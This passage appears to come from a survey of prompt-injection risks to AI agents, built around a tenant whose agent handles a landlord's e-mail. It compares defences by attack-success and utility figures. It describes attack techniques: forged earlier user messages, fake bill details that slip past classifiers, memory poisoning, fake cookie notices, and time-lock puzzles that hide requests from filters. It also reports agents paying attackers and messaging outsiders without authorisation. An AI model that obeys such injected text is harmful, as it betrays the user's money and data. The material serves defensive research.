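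Training the agent to resist injections did not help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54.0% of the e-mails containing the false claim, and its Meta SecAlign version replied to 88.2%. The Meta SecAlign version also replied to 85.1% of the e-mails without the claim, so it seems to have been worse in general at keeping to the user's request.

These fixed e-mails succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.67% of cases. An adaptive attacker, a second copy of the model that rewrote the e-mails with up to 45 attempts per case, succeeded in 96.7%. It most often forged an earlier message from the user, which the agent treated as genuine. The agent's system prompt told it to act without asking the user first, so the 96.7% rate is weak evidence about products that ask for confirmation.

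### How much the request leaves open

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how attack success depends on what the user leaves unsaid. The tool writes adaptive attacks for two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, works out why some did better, and writes a new one. The software inserts it into a document, runs the defended agent on every user task involving that document, and counts the successes. It repeats this six times for each attack goal. The attacking model sees only the number of successes, much less than the attackers in the tests by Nasr and colleagues could see.

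Ma and colleagues sorted the users' tasks by hand into three types:

- *Fully specified.* The request gives the action and every detail, such as changing the user's address to one she supplies.
- *Details open.* The request names the action but leaves some details to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file.
- *Action open.* The request leaves the action itself to outside text, such as doing everything on a to-do list. The tenant's request is of this type.

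The table shows AutoDojo's success rates on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. ProtectAI is a text classifier like PIGuard. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE restrict the agent's actions, as described below.

| Defence | Fully specified (127 cases) | Details open (238 cases) | Action open (24 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
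| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

PIGuard had stopped every static attack in the same test, but AutoDojo got past it. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard removed most of the static injection because it read like a command. AutoDojo instead wrote false payment details that looked like part of the bill. PIGuard let them through, and the agent paid the attacker and told the user that the bill was settled.

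The right-hand column rests on only four user tasks, three of them in the simulated Slack chat. Most of the fully specified cases come from the travel environment, where attacks on the undefended agent succeeded least often, so part of the gap may reflect the environments. AgentDyn has twelve action-open tasks. In its coding and shopping environments, the fully specified tasks were the safest, but not in its daily-life environment. With Gemini 2.5 Flash undefended, attacks on AgentDyn succeeded more often when only the details were open (65.5%) than when the action was open (52.6%). The results are good evidence that a precise request is safer, but not that leaving the action open is always worse than leaving the details open.

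GPT-5.4-mini, a more resistant model, showed the same pattern. Without a defence, it failed in 3.9% of the fully specified AgentDojo cases and 33.3% of the action-open ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed too rarely to show any pattern.

### Attacks that resemble social engineering

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with plausible stories. In one example, outside researchers wrote an e-mail about a company restructuring, with a believable list of tasks. The e-mail claimed that the reader's AI assistant was fully authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to a certain address. The user's request was almost as open as the tenant's. She asked ChatGPT to research the day's e-mails and check every source that might concern her new-employee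 process, and the attack worked in 50% of tests.

OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss such attacks. To catch them, a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the facts needed to check it.

The company therefore recommends treating an agent like a customer service worker. An employer expects some customers to deceive its staff, so it caps the refunds each worker can give. Similarly, an agent's developers would identify each way that outside text could lead to a dangerous action, and limit that action. ChatGPT's Safe Url safeguard is designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

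OpenAI says its safety training already defeats most of the attacks the company knows of, but it gives no figures for how often Safe Url catches the rest or interrupts legitimate work. Safe Url also protects only information, so the developer would need a separate limit to protect the tenant's rent, such as a maximum payment or a list of approved recipients.

### Injections that act later

An injection can take effect some time after the agent reads it. CoDeL, described earlier, trains agents to resist injections that take effect later in the same run, but an agent with long-term memory can carry false information from one conversation to another.

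Suppose the tenant's agent reads a forged e-mail in March and saves the false bank details to its memory. When she asks it to pay the rent in April, the account number comes from the agent's own notes, and the e-mail is no longer there for a classifier or an analyst model to examine. Christodorescu and colleagues include SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory, among their 11 case studies of real attacks.

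A longer history can also help an attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that earlier legitimate requests made agents better at refusing improper ones, but they warn, without having tested it, that an attacker could shape these early exchanges to make a later demand look normal. AgentDojo and the public competition described earlier also test one user request at a time, so their success rates exclude attacks that wait for a later conversation. A developer can record the source of each stored note and treat a note taken from an e-mail with the same suspicion as the e-mail. This preserves the warning about the source but does not show whether the account number is correct.

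### Whether recognition has a limit in principle

David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk and damage from this one. He infers this from how current models work, which doesn't prove that a repair is impossible.

The tenant's request shows a deeper problem with the comparison to SQL injection. Parameterised queries work because a database never needs to take commands from what a visitor types, but the tenant wants her agent to take instructions from the message. Even with a perfect boundary between instructions and data, the agent would still have to work out which instructions to follow. The version of DataFilter that Wang and colleagues trained without the user's request would have deleted the landlord's real requests along with any attack.

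Three groups of researchers have tried to prove that recognition has limits. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the landlord really has changed banks, and in the other, an attacker has sent the same message from the landlord's account. If the agent pays with probability *p* whenever it sees this message, then

P(pays the attacker) + P(fails to pay the landlord) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

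An agent that pays 10% of the time pays the attacker in 10% of the forged cases and fails to pay the landlord in 90% of the genuine ones. Training cannot lower both error rates at once, because the agent sees the same thing in both situations. The proof is sound, but it applies only if the agent cannot verify the account independently, and it does not show how often such identical pairs occur. If most messages can be verified, the overall error rate could still be low.

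Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that screen prompts for harmful requests in general. An attacker hides a request inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a known amount of computing time to solve, and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. A powerful model has time to solve the puzzle and obey the request, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

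The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also requires a model specially built to solve the puzzles and follow what it finds, which is unrealistic. The difference in computing power is realistic, since PromptGuard is tiny compared with most agents' models. The theorem therefore shows that no filtering method can protect every possible model, but not that a filter for a particular agent must fail. Ball and colleagues nevertheless conclude more broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe.

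Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a defence *D* that rewrites each prompt *x* before the model reads it. A function *f*(*x*) scores how unsafe the result is, and a score below *τ* counts as safe. They prove that *D* cannot have all three of these properties:

1. *Continuity.* Similar prompts receive similar rewrites.
2. *Preserved utility.* *D*(*x*) = *x* for every safe prompt.
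3. *Completeness.* *f*(*D*(*x*)) < *τ* for every prompt.

As a safe prompt is changed gradually into an unsafe one, *D* leaves each version unchanged until the score reaches *τ*. By continuity, it must also leave unchanged the version whose score is exactly *τ*, which does not count as safe.

This basic result guarantees only a borderline failure, and Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions to show that clearly unsafe prompts get through. It also requires prompts that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, whereas real text consists of separate tokens. A classifier that either passes or blocks a text is not continuous, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude trained models, output filters and human review, so their result covers few of the defences that developers use.

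Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem is the simplest of the three and the most relevant to the tenant. Her agent lacks a fact about the world that it cannot get by reading the message more carefully.

### Asking the user

The tenant can easily say whether she wants to send her passport, but she probably cannot say whether the new account number is the landlord's unless she phones him on a number she already has. Confirmation therefore works well for questions about her wishes, but less well for facts she would have to check. Confirming requests also takes her time, and she may start approving them without reading them, as with false alarms from a classifier.

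Even a general rule about when to ask for approval can help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 100 e-mail threads in which a colleague made two requests, one authorised and one that involved writing to an outsider without permission. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed her approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%, and the agents still did the authorised work. Because GPT-5.2 still broke the rule in some threads, software should enforce it instead of leaving it to the model. No attacker tried to forge the approval in this test.

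Asking questions may also be risky. According to Ma and colleagues, an earlier study, *ASPI*, found that agents became much more susceptible to injection when seeking clarification of an ambiguous task. The software should therefore take the answer directly from the user and never from a document the agent has read.

### Narrow permissions

David C recommends a simple rule from a public discussion between two programmers. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading the landlord's message, an agent could do nothing with the tenant's accounts, because the landlord has no authority over them. This would protect her money but also prevent the agent from paying the rent.

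Other designs try to give the agent the permissions each task needs. Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may use. DRIFT plans the expected steps and checks any departure from them. ROPE blocks a sensitive action if a value the action depends on, such as an account number, came from outside text rather than the user. CaMeL, explained below, fixes the whole plan in advance. The next table gives Ma and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini, using the static attack or AutoDojo, whichever succeeded more often.

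| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 66.7% | 59.1% | 46.7% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 63.2% | 15.2% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 6.4% | 49.1% | 7.7% | 18.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 59.6% | 2.9% | 43.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 26.3% | not tested | not tested |

Progent only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks it reduced the number from 28 out of 60 to four. ROPE has the best balance in the table. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also created ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

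The restrictions that keep attack success rates low on action-open tasks can also block legitimate actions. Ma and colleagues explain that Progent and DRIFT often limit the agent to reading when the request does not name an action. This would stop an attacker from making the agent pay the wrong account, but it would also stop the agent from confirming the tenant's inspection.

A fixed check can work very well when the forbidden outcome is easy to define. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that searches a model's answers for known secrets before anyone sees them. No secret leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. The program only compares strings, so no text can change what it checks for. But the developer has to list the secrets in advance, and the check can miss encoded secrets, as with the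 passport numbers discussed earlier. A check of this kind could protect the tenant's passport number, but it could not determine whether the landlord should have it.

### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, which comes from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, prevents outside text from changing the agent's plan. It works in three steps:

1. *Plan.* A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out.
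2. *Read.* A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values such as amounts and dates from outside text.
3. *Check.* An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against security policies.

If the finance manager asks which invoices are due, the program searches her inbox, extracts the due dates and lists them. The attacker's line about the auditor might corrupt a date, but it cannot add a step that forwards the report.

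In Ma and colleagues' tests on five models, AutoDojo never succeeded against CaMeL in more than 1.8% of AgentDojo cases, but CaMeL lowered benign utility by between 25 and 51 percentage points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which already resisted nearly all of these attacks, CaMeL cut attack success only slightly, from 1.8% to 0.5%, but greatly reduced benign utility, from 70.2% to 40.4%.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs about as well as an unprotected agent on ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues found otherwise for the models they tested, even though they used CaMeL's original code and policies. More capable models might lose less performance, since planning without seeing any results is difficult. Ma and colleagues also cite earlier tests on AgentDyn in which no attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but its utility was zero with or without attacks. They blame the many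 policies CaMeL would need for each environment.

CaMeL also needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes the program before seeing any of the outputs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats this as a modest burden, since developers have to describe these formats only once for each set of tools.

Agents that operate a computer through screenshots are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the privileged model write a program with branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice. These programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

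Attackers cannot add steps to such a program, but they can influence which branch it takes. In one of Foerster and colleagues' attacks, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement leads the agent to the attacker's website. The attacker can also place the notice on a page he expects the agent to visit later. Policies do little to help here, because the interpreter cannot distinguish a click on a harmful button from a click on a safe one.

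CaMeL cannot carry out the tenant's request as she phrased it, because the steps are in the landlord's message and the privileged model never reads that message. A developer could instead have a model without tools first list what the landlord wants. The tenant would approve the inspection and the rent but refuse to send her passport, and CaMeL would plan from the approved items alone. She would do part of the work she had hoped to delegate, and she would still have to phone the landlord about the new account.
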